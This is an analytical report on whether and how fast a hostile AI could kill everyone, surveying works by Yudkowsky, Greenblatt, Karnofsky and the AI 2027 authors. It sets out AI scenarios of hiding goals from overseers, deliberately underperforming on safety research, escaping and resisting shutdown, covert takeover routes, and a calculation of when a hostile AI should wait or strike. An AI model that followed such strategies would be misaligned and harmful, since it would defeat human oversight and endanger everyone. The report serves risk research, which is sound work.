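# Could a hostile AI quickly kill everyone, on Earth and in space?

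## Takeover, killing and extinction as separate events

Researchers on catastrophic risk disagree sharply about how quickly artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction. Suppose a company builds a superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at almost every intellectual task, and it sets out to remove humanity. Most of the world's roughly eight billion people live in or near towns that depend on electricity, food deliveries and hospitals, but some live on remote islands, in Arctic villages, at Antarctic stations or aboard submarines, and a handful live in orbit. Could the system kill all of them, and would it need an afternoon, a decade or several centuries?

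### Four durations

Any answer combines four lengths of time, which the debate often conflates. The first is takeoff, the rise of AI from roughly human level to far above it. The others are the time an AI would need to seize power, to kill most people, and to reach the last survivors, including the off-world population: anyone living in orbit, on the Moon, on Mars or further out. "Fast" here means days to months, and "slow" means years or decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book supplied much of the field's vocabulary, defines these terms differently. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, he counts a takeoff of minutes to days as fast, one of months or years as moderate, and one of decades or centuries as slow. He would therefore call an eight-month takeoff moderate, although it counts as fast here.

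An invented timeline shows how far apart the four can lie. In January 2035 an AI matches the best engineers at the company that runs it. Six years pass before it outclasses every human expert. In January 2041 it needs nine days to seize the world's power grids, military communications and chip factories. Few people die, and for a generation humanity lives on under its rule. From 2070 the heat from its factories and power plants ruins harvests, and over fifteen years most people die. A settlement on Mars holds out until 2130. Other combinations are just as easy to construct:

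| Invented case | Takeoff | Seizing power | Killing most people | Reaching the last ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick coup, slow deaths (the timeline above) | 6 years | 9 days | 15 years | 45 years |
| Quick takeoff, patient politics, then a massacre | 3 weeks | 10 years | 2 days | never |
| Slow takeoff, then one strike that is also the coup | 20 years | 2 days | 2 days | 1 month |
| Bloodless takeover | 5 days | 1 day | never | never |

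Mass killing could happen before, during or after an AI takeover, or without a successful one. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt gives three reasons why a takeover might kill people: killing many people might help the AI win or keep power; the rapid growth of AI-run factories, mines and power plants after a takeover might kill people as a by-product; or the AI might actively want people dead. Killing for power would come before or during the takeover, and deaths from industrial growth would come after it. Greenblatt adds that failed takeover attempts could also kill many people. Before an AI could kill its own workforce, it would have to be able to run and repair its power supply, chips and machines without human labour. That is one reason why an AI might seize power quickly and then leave people alive for a long time.

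The durations still affect one another. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* points out that Bostrom's case for an AI gaining an overwhelming lead rests mainly on a very quick takeoff, because existing institutions would have no time to check the system if takeoff took only hours or days. In the discussion under Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for the same reading group, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepted that very fast changes in capability would probably produce such a lead, especially if they took the world by surprise. Without rapid change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. A fast takeoff therefore makes a fast seizure of power more likely, but it doesn't determine how long killing would take, since an AI that can seize power in a day may have no reason to kill anyone that soon.

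In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin argues that mass killing and extinction are closely linked, because armies, hospitals, electricity grids and supply chains keep deaths low until they fail, and little protects the survivors afterwards. He therefore expects either few deaths or almost total loss of life. He puts 63% on a superintelligence killing less than 1% of humanity, 8% on it killing between 1% and 99%, and 29% on extinction or a tiny remnant in zoo-like captivity. One of his comparisons is with airliner accidents, which mostly kill nobody but often kill everyone aboard when they do kill. The comparison is weakest for people whom a first attack misses because they are remote, sheltered, at sea or off Earth. A fishing crew in the South Pacific depends far less on European hospitals than airline passengers depend on their plane, and the collapse of those hospitals would not help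 an attacker reach the crew.

### From a lead in power to the death of everyone

Takeover means that AI systems seize effectively all power from humans, whether or not anyone dies. Greenblatt's definition also requires that no group of humans controls the AIs, and that the AIs did not acquire their power through deals that they largely honour. It therefore excludes a dictator who conquers the world with an obedient superintelligence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, likewise lists human takeover as a separate danger. Greenblatt counts all the power of civilisations that originate on Earth, which would include the power of a large colony on Mars. A small outpost would add little to the total.

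An AI might acquire this power openly or by stealth. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes routes ranging from a single system that acts cooperatively and then suddenly turns on its operators, to people handing over economic, political and social functions piece by piece until they hold none. Daniel Kokotajlo suggested in the reading-group discussion that a violent takeover might look like a third world war between human factions rather than a war against machines, with an AI advising one faction and in charge when the fighting ended.

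A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to defeat all rivals combined. A reader in that discussion quotes Bostrom's definition, "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination", and gives the example of the United States in the first year after 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs. Another reader doubted that this lead was enough, because the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its army and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942. Even if it was enough, the United States did not try to conquer the world, so having such an advantage is different from using it. States as well as AIs can hold a decisive strategic advantage. Amadori and colleagues use the term "dominance doctrine" for the expectation that the first builder of superintelligence will gain one and keep the system under control.

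Disempowerment leaves humans alive but permanently without control over their future. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that a disempowered population could be large, healthy and prosperous, and that disempowerment need not begin with a disaster. They also stress that the loss of control must be permanent, so people who delegate decisions to machines, or even lose control for a time, are not disempowered while they keep a realistic way of taking the decisions back.

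Extinction is the death of every human. A catastrophe that killed billions would fall short of it, and so would the end of industrial civilisation if some people lived on. The argument for extinction consequently has to carry more than the argument for disaster. On Sienicki and Sienicki's account it must show why human intervention, adaptation and plain biological survival would all fail, though people live scattered across the globe and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees. They express part of this as a conditional probability. Let *F* be a harmful process that AI sets going, and let *Q* be the probability that humanity avoids extinction if *F* happens. Then

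P(extinction | F) = 1 − Q,

and the probability of extinction by this route is P(F) × (1 − Q). With invented numbers, a 10% chance of an AI-made catastrophe and a 95% chance that somebody survives it give 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5%. A person who thinks the catastrophe very likely and a person who thinks survival very unlikely can arrive at the same product for quite different reasons.

*Q* also means little without a deadline. The chance that someone is still alive may be close to 1 a week after an attack and far lower a century later. Much of the apparent disagreement about extinction comes from comparing estimates with different deadlines. Greenblatt counts as extinction any case in which an AI takeover causes the death of every human in the universe within 300 years, so we can infer little from his estimate about whether the deaths would come quickly. He also counts people as dead if an AI alters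 their minds beyond recognition without their consent, but not if they willingly become digital copies.

### Why an AI might turn hostile

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers did not intend and would reject. Training, rather than line-by-line programming, shapes a modern system's goals, and it can reward something close to the intended goal but not the same. The resulting goal need not involve people. For example, a system might value nothing except proving theorems. More computers would help it do that and a shutdown would stop it, but people own the computers and can shut it down. Continued operation and control over resources help with almost any goal, and people can be obstacles to both.

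Sienicki and Sienicki deny that catastrophe requires malice, consciousness or hatred. They add that the argument does not show that every capable AI must seek power or resist correction, because that depends on the system and the constraints around it. A separate literature addresses how likely misalignment is and whether better training could prevent it. The rest of this report assumes a hostile AI exists and asks only whether it could succeed, and how fast.

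### The debate from 1965 to 2026

The idea of a runaway rise in machine intelligence goes back to the British mathematician Irving John Good. His 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined such a machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", a takeoff in which AI improves AI and each round makes the next one quicker. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depended on building the machine early, and he did not predict extinction.

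In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the intelligence explosion on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. In Yudkowsky's scenario, as Haggstrom (2013) summarises it, an AI improves itself so quickly that within weeks or even hours it is smart enough to take over the world. This timescale covers only the AI's self-improvement, but readers can easily assume that killing eight billion people would be just as fast.

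In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson starts from an imaginary firm, UberTool, that plans to improve its own tools in secret until it can burst out and dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team built tools for making better tools and by 1968 could demonstrate the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart lost most of his funding a few years later and displaced nobody. Hanson argued that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community, and he asked why a small team of AI minds should escape that limit. Yudkowsky answered that the outcome depends on how fast a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement, and that this explained why human brains took over and Engelbart did not. He also argued that superior power alone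 does not settle what happens to people, because a mind more powerful than all others could still be friendly if it had no wish to kill them or order them about. The later debate has often overlooked this distinction between a mind's power and how it treats people.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) turned these arguments into a systematic theory. Bostrom compared humanity's position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. In his model of takeoff, intelligence grows at a rate equal to "optimisation power" (the effort and skill put into improving the system) divided by "recalcitrance" (how strongly the system resists improvement). After a point he calls crossover, the AI itself supplies most of the effort. If effort then rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence doubles at regular intervals; if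 recalcitrance falls, each doubling takes less time than the last. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely. The reading group's chapter summary expresses doubt, chiefly because the argument assumes either that growth is explosive before crossover or that crossover is near.

Discussions in 2025 and 2026 have focused more on what happens after takeoff. *AI 2027* sets out a detailed scenario for the arrival of superhuman AI. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Adler's review retells the book's comparison with a landing on Mars, where engineers can only approximate the real conditions until the craft enters the atmosphere. Greenblatt's notes call it implausible that takeover would almost certainly kill everyone, which bears directly on the book's title. Amadori and colleagues also describe a "replacement doctrine", whose adherents expect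 AI to take over much human work without ending or fundamentally reshaping civilisation.

Four positions stand out in the debate over how quickly a hostile AI could kill everyone. Yudkowsky and those who share his view think that a superintelligence could hide its intentions until it was able to kill nearly everyone in one sudden strike. Greenblatt expects takeover to be the central event, with deaths coming later or limited to part of humanity. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* reports that forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a contest on the probability of global catastrophes, often objected that killing close to all humans is incredibly difficult, because large populations already live in remote and harsh places and a refuge (a place prepared for a group to survive a catastrophe and rebuild) would add to their number. Those who expect AI power to be spread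 among many competitors, as Hanson did, hold that human defences and rival AIs would detect an attack, contain it or strike back before it could finish.

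## The case that an AI could kill nearly everyone in one sudden strike

Yudkowsky and those who share his view make two predictions about a hostile superintelligence. It will behave well for as long as it might lose a fight, and its first open attack will leave almost nobody alive. The reasoning behind the patience runs as follows:

1. A misaligned AI that wants power has reason to hide its goals until it can win.
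2. If it attacked too early, people could shut it down or retrain it, or a rival AI could help to defeat it.
3. Waiting improves its chances, because it gains skill, machines and trust.
4. It therefore makes its first openly hostile move only when it is almost certain to win, and the attack surprises its victims however long the preparation took.

All four steps could be true even if an AI took control of every army and power grid overnight and harmed no one. The argument that it would kill nearly everyone also has to assume that killing them is how it would take control, or that it would choose to kill them as it took control.

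### Why an AI would hide

Yudkowsky explained why he expects concealment in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" (2022). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI that can match people across most intellectual work. He argues that an AI that understands its own situation can choose its visible behaviour to mislead the people watching it, even about whether it has that understanding. He adds that destroying humanity becomes a real option only once the AI expects to defeat its makers. Attacking before then would be foolish, so a clean record from that period is weak evidence of what the AI will do later.

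Good behavior is weaker evidence that an AI is harmless if a hostile AI would be good at hiding. Suppose overseers think a system is equally likely to be hostile or harmless, and that a hostile system has a 90% chance of getting through each month without revealing its hostility. It then has a 0.9¹², or about 28%, chance of getting through a year, while a harmless system is certain to do so. After a year with no sign of hostility, the overseers should lower their estimate of the probability that the system is hostile from 50% to 0.28/1.28, or about 22%. If a hostile system would never reveal itself, the estimate should stay at 50% however long the system behaves well.

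Some real systems have failed to hide their misbehavior. *AI 2027* cites an OpenAI training run in which models cheated the grading system, and researchers caught them partly because the models had written "let's hack" in their reasoning. But Yudkowsky argues in his essay that deliberate deception may not appear naturally until systems are dangerous, and that problems developers suppress in less capable systems can return in more capable ones. That may be right, but a developing AI could well go through a stage at which it schemes and hides it badly, which would give people a warning.

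People might not act on warning signs. In *AI 2027*, an AI called Agent-4 secretly sabotages safety research at a fictional company, OpenBrain. Its overseers grow suspicious when adding random noise to the system improves its performance on some safety tasks, as though it had been doing them badly on purpose. A committee still votes 6–4 to keep using it. *AI 2027* considers it very plausible that a real company would notice nothing. *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025) tells a similar story, starting with ordinary models in early 2025. An AI called U3 appears cooperative while developing hidden goals, and it secretly gains control of its makers' infrastructure. People raise concerns, but decision-makers ignore most of them because of commercial and geopolitical competition.

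### Whether waiting pays

The strongest part of the argument is that attacking early would be dangerous for the AI, at least while people still control its electricity. In *AI 2027*, the successor system Agent-5 could plausibly launch a coup by December 2027, but people could probably still "pull the plug". They also have nuclear weapons and more physical power than the AI, and might stop it permanently.

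It is less clear how much danger a hostile AI would face from rival AIs. Yudkowsky himself argues in "AGI Ruin" that twenty superintelligences with different goals would naturally cooperate with one another and leave humanity out. If so, an AI might be able to make a deal with a rival, and would then have less reason to fear being overtaken. Without a deal, the rival might expose its plot or overtake it, which would give the AI a reason to hurry.

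The value of patience therefore depends on a comparison. Let *p* be the chance that an attack today succeeds, *p′* the chance that it would succeed a month from now, and *h* the chance that within the month people expose the AI or a rival overtakes it. Assume that exposure means defeat and that delay has no other cost. Waiting another month pays if

(1 − h) × p′ > p.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI has a 60% chance of winning, which would rise to 70% if it waited a month at a 5% risk of exposure. It should wait, because 0.95 × 0.70 is 66.5%. Once its chance is 97% and would rise only to 98%, it should attack, because waiting would lower its chance to 93.1%. This is the patient AI of the argument, which strikes when victory is nearly certain. But if its chance is 10% and would rise to 12% in a month, with a 20% risk of exposure, waiting would leave it with 9.6%. It does better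 to attack at once, although it will probably lose. An AI would therefore hold out for a near-certain first strike only if it could stay hidden with little risk of exposure and stay ahead in the meantime.

*AI 2027* assumes that the AI can wait before attacking. It argues that the AI would lose only a tiny part of the universe it could eventually reach if it started colonising space a few years later, but might lose everything if it attacked too early. Yudkowsky's essay gives a reason to doubt that an AI could wait so comfortably. He expects that within two years of the first group becoming able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. He uses this to show how little time people have, but a plotting AI would face the same deadline.

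AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a scenario in which misaligned AIs no longer benefit from waiting to act. It reuses Agent-4 from the group's earlier *AI 2027*, but gives OpenBrain two American competitors only a month behind it. Tests in October 2027 suggest that Agent-4 is probably misaligned, and the president orders its shutdown. It escapes, having already allied itself with a misaligned Chinese AI. By late November the two AIs put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%. They could gather more weapons, but a better-supplied American AI is about to leave them behind, so they immediately try to provoke a great war. When the United States declines to escalate, they negotiate a deal that gives them three quarters of space and leaves humanity the Earth and the remaining quarter.

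Commenting on that story, Kokotajlo conceded a flaw in the alternative, more hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, in which Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" when people decide to shut it down. He thinks it would probably resist. An AI facing shutdown might fight openly despite poor odds, which would give the world a warning it wouldn't get from a more patient AI.

Even where waiting does help an AI, that supports the conclusion that it would win, but not that it would kill everyone. An AI that is almost certain to win has the least need to kill people for its own safety, because nobody can stop it any longer. Yudkowsky's answer is that people are made of atoms the AI could use for something else, so it loses something by leaving them alive. Free people could also build a second superintelligence, which might be a serious opponent. That risk gives the AI a reason to act quickly, but seizing the chip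 factories would also remove it. The use it has for people's atoms gives it a reason to kill them eventually, but not on the first day.

### Death within the same second

Most of the numbered points in "AGI Ruin" concern the difficulty of giving an AI the right goals, and only one describes how it could kill everyone. There, Yudkowsky claims that a sufficiently capable AI would soon need no human infrastructure. His usual example is nanotechnology, machines built at the scale of molecules. In this scenario, the AI obtains the first machines through people who don't know whom they are working for, the machines spread around the world unnoticed, and they all act at a preset moment. He writes that losing to such a system would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead "within the same second".

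Yudkowsky calls this a lower bound, because a superintelligence would find a method at least as good as the one he thought of. The single second covers only the coordinated deaths, not the slow preparation before them, and he doesn't estimate how long that preparation would take. *Contra EY*, a reply to the essay, objects that the AI would need years of trial and error to make such machines work. That dispute affects how long the preparation would take and whether the attack is possible at all, but the strike itself could still be quick after thirty years of laboratory work.

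Yudkowsky means literally everyone. He writes that if there are any survivors, people will have solved the problem of aligning AI, and that he would gladly accept a powerful AI with a less than 50% chance of killing over a billion people. But an AI's willingness to wait until it is sure to win doesn't by itself explain why the last few thousand people would die in the same second as everyone else. The first strike would only need to destroy organised resistance. If it missed the crew of a submarine or the staff of an Antarctic station, the AI's victory would be just as secure, and it could deal with them a week or a century later.

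### The slower killing in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares tells a much longer extinction story, in which the deaths are drawn out. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, a company called Galvanic runs a new AI, Sable, overnight on 200,000 processors to work on famous mathematical problems. Sable proves several modest theorems but deliberately avoids the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, because a proof would attract too much attention. Galvanic releases Sable to corporate customers within days. Its copies begin to cooperate, steal the file that contains Sable, and set up a hidden instance on 2,000 processors.

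Sable faces the same alignment problem as its makers, so it can't yet improve itself safely, because retraining might change its goals. It spends two months gathering money, human helpers and influence. Three months later, its main worry is competing AIs, some of them in military laboratories it cannot reach. It still depends on a working technological civilisation, so it wants to weaken human control without bringing everything to a halt. It secretly starts an epidemic that lets it choose whom to save.

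In the scenario, a tenth of humanity is dead six months after the outbreak, about 800 million people at today's population. The illness returns a year later, and factories build humanoid robots to replace the dead workers. A year after that, the reader appears in the story as a patient receiving the diagnosis. Sable becomes superintelligent only in the third year after leaving the laboratory, and the remaining people die after that. According to the scenario, Sable would probably kill them deliberately, but they might also die from rising heat, crop loss, or solar panels around the sun blocking the light.

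By the story's dates, at least two and a half years pass between the outbreak and the last deaths. Sable also disguises the killing. The authorities arrest a human researcher for the outbreak, and the world hands over its processors to a smaller version of Sable, which designs treatments for individual patients. When the first people fall ill, humanity doesn't realize it is at war. The story differs from the argument it accompanies in that Sable strikes before it is superintelligent, under pressure from rivals, and keeps its hostility secret while hundreds of millions die.

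Yudkowsky and Soares anticipate some of this in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They wanted "an especially slow and comprehensible scenario", and they thought a faster story would have felt less plausible to readers, though real history often moves in bursts, as it did on the morning in August 1945 when the world learned of the atomic bomb. So the drawn-out killing doesn't mean that they reject a faster one, but it leaves readers of the book without a worked example of the sudden death that Yudkowsky described in 2022.

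### Predicting defeat without predicting the moves

The book doesn't present Sable's story as a forecast. Its online *Resources for Part II* says that each choice in a story can be plausible while the whole path is very unlikely, and that an outcome can still be predictable if many paths lead to it. It gives the example of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. A person playing Stockfish can't predict its moves, because anyone who could would play as well as it does, but can safely predict losing. "AGI Ruin" uses the example of an air conditioner. People in the thirteenth century who were shown the design still wouldn't see why cold air came out, because they didn't know the physics that the machine exploits.

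This is why refuting a single method changes little. Suppose an AI has twenty independent routes to victory, each with a 10% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Proving one of them impossible lowers that to about 86%. But real routes may depend on the same thing. If every route requires the AI to keep its power stations and chip factories running without people, and it has only a 30% chance of managing that, its total chance can't exceed 30%, however many routes it has. Requiring that most people die within hours also rules out routes that rely on gradual persuasion or economic pressure.

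The chess comparison has limits too. Chess players start with equal forces, but people would start with nearly all the soldiers, mines and power stations. A very strong player who gives up enough pieces at the start can lose to a much weaker one. In the discussion of *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, a post about an experiment with such handicaps, one contributor noted that a losing player could also flip over the board, and that it is hard to outthink a missile heading for your server farm at 800 kilometres an hour. We can also be confident that Stockfish will win without knowing how many moves it will need. And chess ends at checkmate, often with many of the loser's pieces still on the board, so the comparison doesn't support the claim that the winner kills everyone.

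The usual objection to predicting defeat without specifying a method is that the prediction is hard to test. People can test the chess program Stockfish by playing it repeatedly, but nobody has fought a superintelligence, and if Yudkowsky is right, nobody would survive the first defeat to record it. If supporters can replace each refuted method with one that humans haven't thought of, no finding in biology or engineering can count against the prediction. It could still be true, but confidence in it has to come from parts of the argument that people can examine, such as whether AIs conceal goals from their trainers, how often a cleverer attacker beats a defender with greater resources, and how far intelligence can shorten physical experiments. Evidence on those questions could raise or lower the probability of defeat without anyone naming a weapon, but the claim that defeat would take only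 hours needs its own evidence.

### The race ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is the most precisely dated version of a sudden strike. Kokotajlo and four co-authors published it in April 2025 with two endings, one in which OpenBrain slows down and one in which it races on. The authors chose 2027 as the single most likely year for superhuman AI, although their median estimates were somewhat later. The events of the race ending run as follows:

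- In September 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is already better than people at AI research. The committee's vote to keep using it comes after a leak to the press in October.
- In November OpenBrain puts Agent-5 to work inside the company, with 400,000 copies acting almost as a single mind. December is probably the last month in which people could have kept control of their future.
- By mid-2028 Agent-5 is far beyond the best human minds in every field. China and the United States, each on its own AI's advice, build weapons and robot factories in special economic zones. By the end of the year the factories produce a million robots a month.
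- In 2029 the two countries agree to replace their AIs with a joint successor, Consensus-1. The agreement is really a bargain between the AIs, and the new system serves both of them.
- In early 2030 the robot economy has filled its zones and large parts of the ocean. For about three months Consensus-1 builds factories and solar panels around the remaining human areas, with official permission.
- In mid-2030 it decides that people are too much of an obstacle and kills most of them "within hours" with biological weapons. Drones hunt down the few survivors, such as people in bunkers and sailors on submarines.

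The attack comes about two years and nine months after Agent-4 arrives in September 2027, about two years and seven months after Agent-5 arrives that November, and two years after the AI surpasses everyone at everything in mid-2028. The killing is much faster, taking only hours from when people start to die. Before that, the weapons spread silently for an unstated length of time.

By 2030 the AI has already taken over, although AI 2027 calls its chapter on that year "Takeover". The AI has captured the political institutions and the media, and everyone knows that people would lose a fight. Consensus-1 doesn't need the strike to win, but kills people because they occupy land it wants. The long delay fits the argument from patience: the AI waits "unusually long" by human standards because more power makes success more certain, and each quiet week increases people's trust. Whether it then kills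 people depends on how much it cares about those in its way. AI 2027 says in one note that Agent-4 might quite plausibly care about human welfare to some extent, and in another that an AI to which the Earth was special could preserve it and mine Mercury and the asteroids instead.

*AI 2027* compares guessing such an AI's strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player, and says the rise in ability during 2027 might plausibly be about five times slower or faster than it depicts. Vitalik Buterin, in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous new powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same.

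### Four scenarios side by side

The table compares the two lethal stories with Yudkowsky's 2022 sketch and the AI Futures Project's scenario of competing AIs. Preparation time is counted from the starting point named in each row to the first mass killing, or to the bargain if one happens instead.

| Scenario | Preparation | Killing | Human survivors | People in space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AGI Ruin" (2022) | No duration given | Everyone on Earth "within the same second" | None | Not discussed; probes later spread outwards at almost the speed of light |
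| *AI 2027*, race ending (2025) | About 2 years 7 months from Agent-5 | Most people within hours; no duration given for the hunt for the rest | None | Not discussed; robots later spread through the solar system |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) | A little over 5 months from Sable's release | At least 2½ years | None | The AI later converts the solid planets into machinery and probes |
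| AI Futures Project (2026) | About 3 months from Agent-4 | No mass killing | Humanity survives | People settle space but keep only a quarter of it |

In Yudkowsky's sketch and the race ending, most people die within a day. The race ending requires years of industrial growth first, while the sketch leaves the preparation unspecified. The book has the shortest preparation of the stories that end in extinction, but by far the slowest killing, because Sable starts killing people while it still needs human workers. An AI may therefore have to kill slowly if it strikes before it can do without people, and reaching that point may take years.

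Neither lethal scenario says much about survivors. *AI 2027* covers those in bunkers and submarines in half a sentence and doesn't estimate how long the drones would need to find them. In its scenario, robots are already doing the manufacturing needed for space exploration in late 2029, so the AI might be able to reach orbit by the time of the attack, but *AI 2027* doesn't describe what happens to anyone who is in orbit when the attack begins.

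## The case that takeover comes first and deaths follow later, or only in part

Greenblatt bases his forecast on the difference between seizing power and killing people. He thinks an AI that had taken over could keep people alive using very little of its resources, so the death toll would depend largely on whether it had any desire to do so. The takeover might not require a superintelligence or a new kind of weapon, because AIs no smarter than people might win by outnumbering them.

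### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky describes one route to takeover in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes. He assumes that the AIs are hostile and willing to cooperate with one another, and that each can do only what a person could do working remotely from a computer. His argument starts from the premise that developing an AI takes far more computation than running it. If developing one takes 300 million times as much computation as running it for a year, the same amount of computation can then run 300 million copies for a year.

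Karnofsky uses figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra to estimate that there could be several hundred million copies of an AI developed around 2036. That is more than 100 times the number of active and reserve personnel in the American armed forces, and equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the hardware they had, so their number might soon reach the billions.

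Karnofsky concedes that large numbers wouldn't protect the AIs at first, because if their plan became obvious, people could attack or shut down the few places that held most of the servers. The AIs would need premises of their own. They could use money, promises or threats to get people to rent these for them, or they could fake signs of ordinary work on a company's servers while using them for something else. From there they could build robots, break into other people's military systems or work on biological weapons. Karnofsky compares the AIs to a population on the edge of revolt, which mostly avoids doomed attacks until it sees a chance to act together. He expects some warning signs, but notes that people also go quickly from peace to fighting in civil wars.

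The argument depends heavily on the AIs cooperating. One objection is that many companies and governments would have their own AIs. Karnofsky answers by supposing that those AIs would join the revolt. If half the AIs stayed loyal, the rebels would face an equal number of AIs on the other side.

Karnofsky uses "defeat" to mean that the AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. His argument doesn't show which they would do, and containment would leave people alive. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, also argues that an AI would need control before it could kill everyone. But AIs of roughly human ability may have the strongest reasons to kill during the struggle for control. Greenblatt expects a weaker AI to kill a larger share of people, because it would find it harder to be sure of winning otherwise.

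### Greenblatt's three causes of death

In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimates that an AI takeover would have about a 25% chance of causing extinction. He also estimates that it would kill about 50% of people on average across possible outcomes, which range from hardly any deaths to no survivors. He describes the notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative.

Most of the extinction risk in Greenblatt's estimate comes from industrial expansion. AI-run industry could boil the oceans or consume the biosphere for energy and materials, and an AI with no reason to keep people alive would let them die. How fast such an economy could grow is disputed. Greenblatt puts the chance that the AI has at least a small motive to spare people at 85%, and the chance that a small motive would be enough to save them at 80%. Together these give a 68% chance that people are spared, which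 he rounds to 70%. He then raises this slightly because some AIs might care about people a good deal and others might not want rapid growth. That leaves about a 25% chance that industry kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

Active motives to kill add less to the risk of deaths. People are everywhere in an AI's training, so it might end up with goals that concern people specifically and are terrible for them. Another party might also pay it to harm people or threaten them with harm. Greenblatt doubts that an AI would keep such narrow goals after thinking them over.

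He is least certain about killing that helps the AI to win or keep power, which he says could take most of humanity or almost nobody. His estimates for the three causes are as follows:

| Cause of death, given a takeover | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large share of people die; about 30% of people in expectation | 15% |
| Active motives to kill | 8% chance that many people die | 4% |
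| Winning or keeping power, if industry has not caused extinction | About 25% of people in expectation | 5% |

Greenblatt doesn't show how he combines the chances of extinction. If humanity had to survive each danger in turn, it would come through all three with a probability of 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or about 78%. Extinction would then have a probability of 22%, close to his 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die from all causes together. Expected deaths are therefore

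0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 35% ≈ 25% + 26% = 51%,

which he rounds to 50%. About half of the expected deaths come from takeovers that leave survivors.

In the discussion under the Redwood Research notes, readers challenged Greenblatt most on whether an AI would kill people to help it take over. One argued that an AI only slightly smarter than humanity would have to worry about missiles, sabotage and a rival AI, and that killing nearly everyone would make the rest of its plan much simpler. Greenblatt replied that early mass killing could provoke a stronger response, and that an AI would run less risk by continuing to gain power quietly. He also asked whether killing 90% of people would give an AI much better odds than killing 30%.

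His other comparison was with military coups, which are often surprisingly bloodless. Several readers objected that coup leaders want a population to rule and foreigners to trade with, and that an AI might want neither. The objection is strong if the AI can run its own power stations and factories. Until then, it needs human workers and may need human allies, so it has some of a coup leader's reasons for restraint.

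### What it would cost to spare people

Greenblatt thinks that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AI could expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build shelters, then hold back the most destructive work until it had moved people into them. Because distant galaxies keep receding, an AI that sets out later can reach fewer of them, but Greenblatt puts this loss at well under one billionth of everything the AI could eventually use.

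Moving eight billion people in 30 days would still mean moving about 3,100 a second, so the estimate assumes that the AI already has a vast industrial base. Greenblatt ties the estimate to a fairly fast takeoff. The AI could also spread the move over a longer period if its factories were not yet making the planet uninhabitable, because only the pause would count as delay.

People could survive in this way even if the AI made the Earth uninhabitable. An AI that cared very slightly about humanity might boil the oceans around the shelters, or scan people's brains and keep only digital copies, which Greenblatt thinks might take closer to a trillionth of its resources. Leaving the Earth habitable and building more in space would delay the AI longer, probably by less than a year and at most by about three.

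Even so, an AI might not save people, though doing so would take few of its resources. It could be impatient and care far more about the next month than about distant galaxies, although Greenblatt thinks such an AI would also be less likely to attempt a takeover and more willing to make a deal with people. Several AIs might be racing one another for resources, so that any that paused to build shelters would fall behind. Or an AI might weakly prefer to keep people alive but never act on it, as people and organisations often fail to do things they would like to do, even when those things take little effort.

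### Soares and Christiano on an indifferent AI

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares argues that an AI with no concern for people would kill everyone for several independent reasons. It could burn the living world for fuel, and the Earth would freeze if the AI surrounded the sun with solar collectors. Soares also thinks that taking people apart would be easier than watching them closely enough to stop them building a second superintelligence. To the reply that humans keep cows, he answers that the number of horses fell dramatically after the car was invented, and that the remaining horses are around mostly because people like them.

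Some of these reasons are weaker than others. Soares recalls, without having checked the figure for years, that burning a square metre of the living world yields about ten times as much energy as a square metre of sunlight provides in a day. If so, solar panels would match that gain in about ten days. The danger of a second superintelligence is more serious, but a commenter replied that several AI guards for every person would take few resources compared with keeping the person alive. Enclosing the sun with solar collectors would be lethal on a much larger scale, and it is the only method on the list that would also threaten settlers on Mars, who could otherwise escape the destruction of the Earth's climate and wildlife. Soares does not estimate how long building the collectors would take.

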